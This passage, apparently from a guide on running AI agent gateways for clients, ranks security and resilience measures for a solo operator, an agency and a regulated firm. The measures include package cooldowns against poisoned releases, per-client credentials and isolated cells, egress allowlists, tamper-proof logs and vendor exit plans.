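A team should start with the practice that prevents the most harm per hour of work. Suppose the agency has a 5% chance each year of installing a poisoned release in its shared system. That would expose all 20 clients, so the average is one client exposure a year. Woodruff found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown might prevent 0.8 exposures a year for about two hours' work, or 0.4 per hour. Cells prevent 6.2 exposures for about 100 hours' work in the first year, or 0.06 per hour. The agency should do both, starting with the cooldown.

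| Order | One person with three clients | The agency with 20 clients | A regulated firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooldown, lockfile and no install scripts | Cooldown, lockfile and no install scripts | Inventory of vendors, and an exit plan for each critical function |
| 2 | Separate keys for each client, with instructions for revoking them | Separate keys and a cell for each client, with the accountancy practice first | Separate machines and administrators for the most sensitive data |
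| 3 | A managed platform, or one cell per client | gVisor, egress allowlists and credential proxies | Credential proxies, allowlists and logs that agents cannot change |
| 4 | Copies of prompts and client records outside the vendor | A test client and staggered updates | A mirror, pinned versions and staged updates |
| 5 | One tested fallback model | An exit plan and a monthly evaluation of a second model | A second vendor, with a full rehearsal |
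| 6 | | A package mirror | Regular checks for drift |

For the person with three clients, attention is the main constraint. Nobody covers a holiday, so a managed platform is often the better choice if its operator patches quickly and it accepts separate keys. The developer in *Why I build a multi-user OpenClaw Gateway* first tried one shared Gateway to avoid the cost and upkeep of many nearly identical agents, but separating the users by labels inside it did not work. Three cells at 1 GB each fit on the $9.99 server. At the same rates as the agency, nine keys and three cells would take a little over eight hours to set up. A mirror and a monthly evaluation would add more upkeep than three clients justify. The Trilogy engineer considers one Gateway enough for a handful of personal agents without sensitive client data, but that does not apply to three paying clients.

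The agency needs separate keys before it relies on cells, because a shared login defeats the cells' isolation. Allowlists and proxies come next because the agents read strangers' email every day. The mirror comes last because email agents rarely install packages, and a cooldown already delays most poisoned releases. The agency should copy each client's records and prompts out of the vendor's platform without waiting for the rest of the exit plan, because the copying takes an afternoon and can't be done after the vendor has closed the account.

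A regulated firm, such as an EU insurer, starts with paperwork because of DORA's rules on exit plans. The inventory also shows which systems hold the most sensitive data, and therefore where separate machines are worth their cost. The firm probably already has a package mirror and staff to run the machines. It may also have to keep its data in one region, for which Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10% more on their recent models. Its standby can stay as empty as the agency's, as long as the firm rehearses the switch with realistic volumes and agrees on rate limits in the contract.
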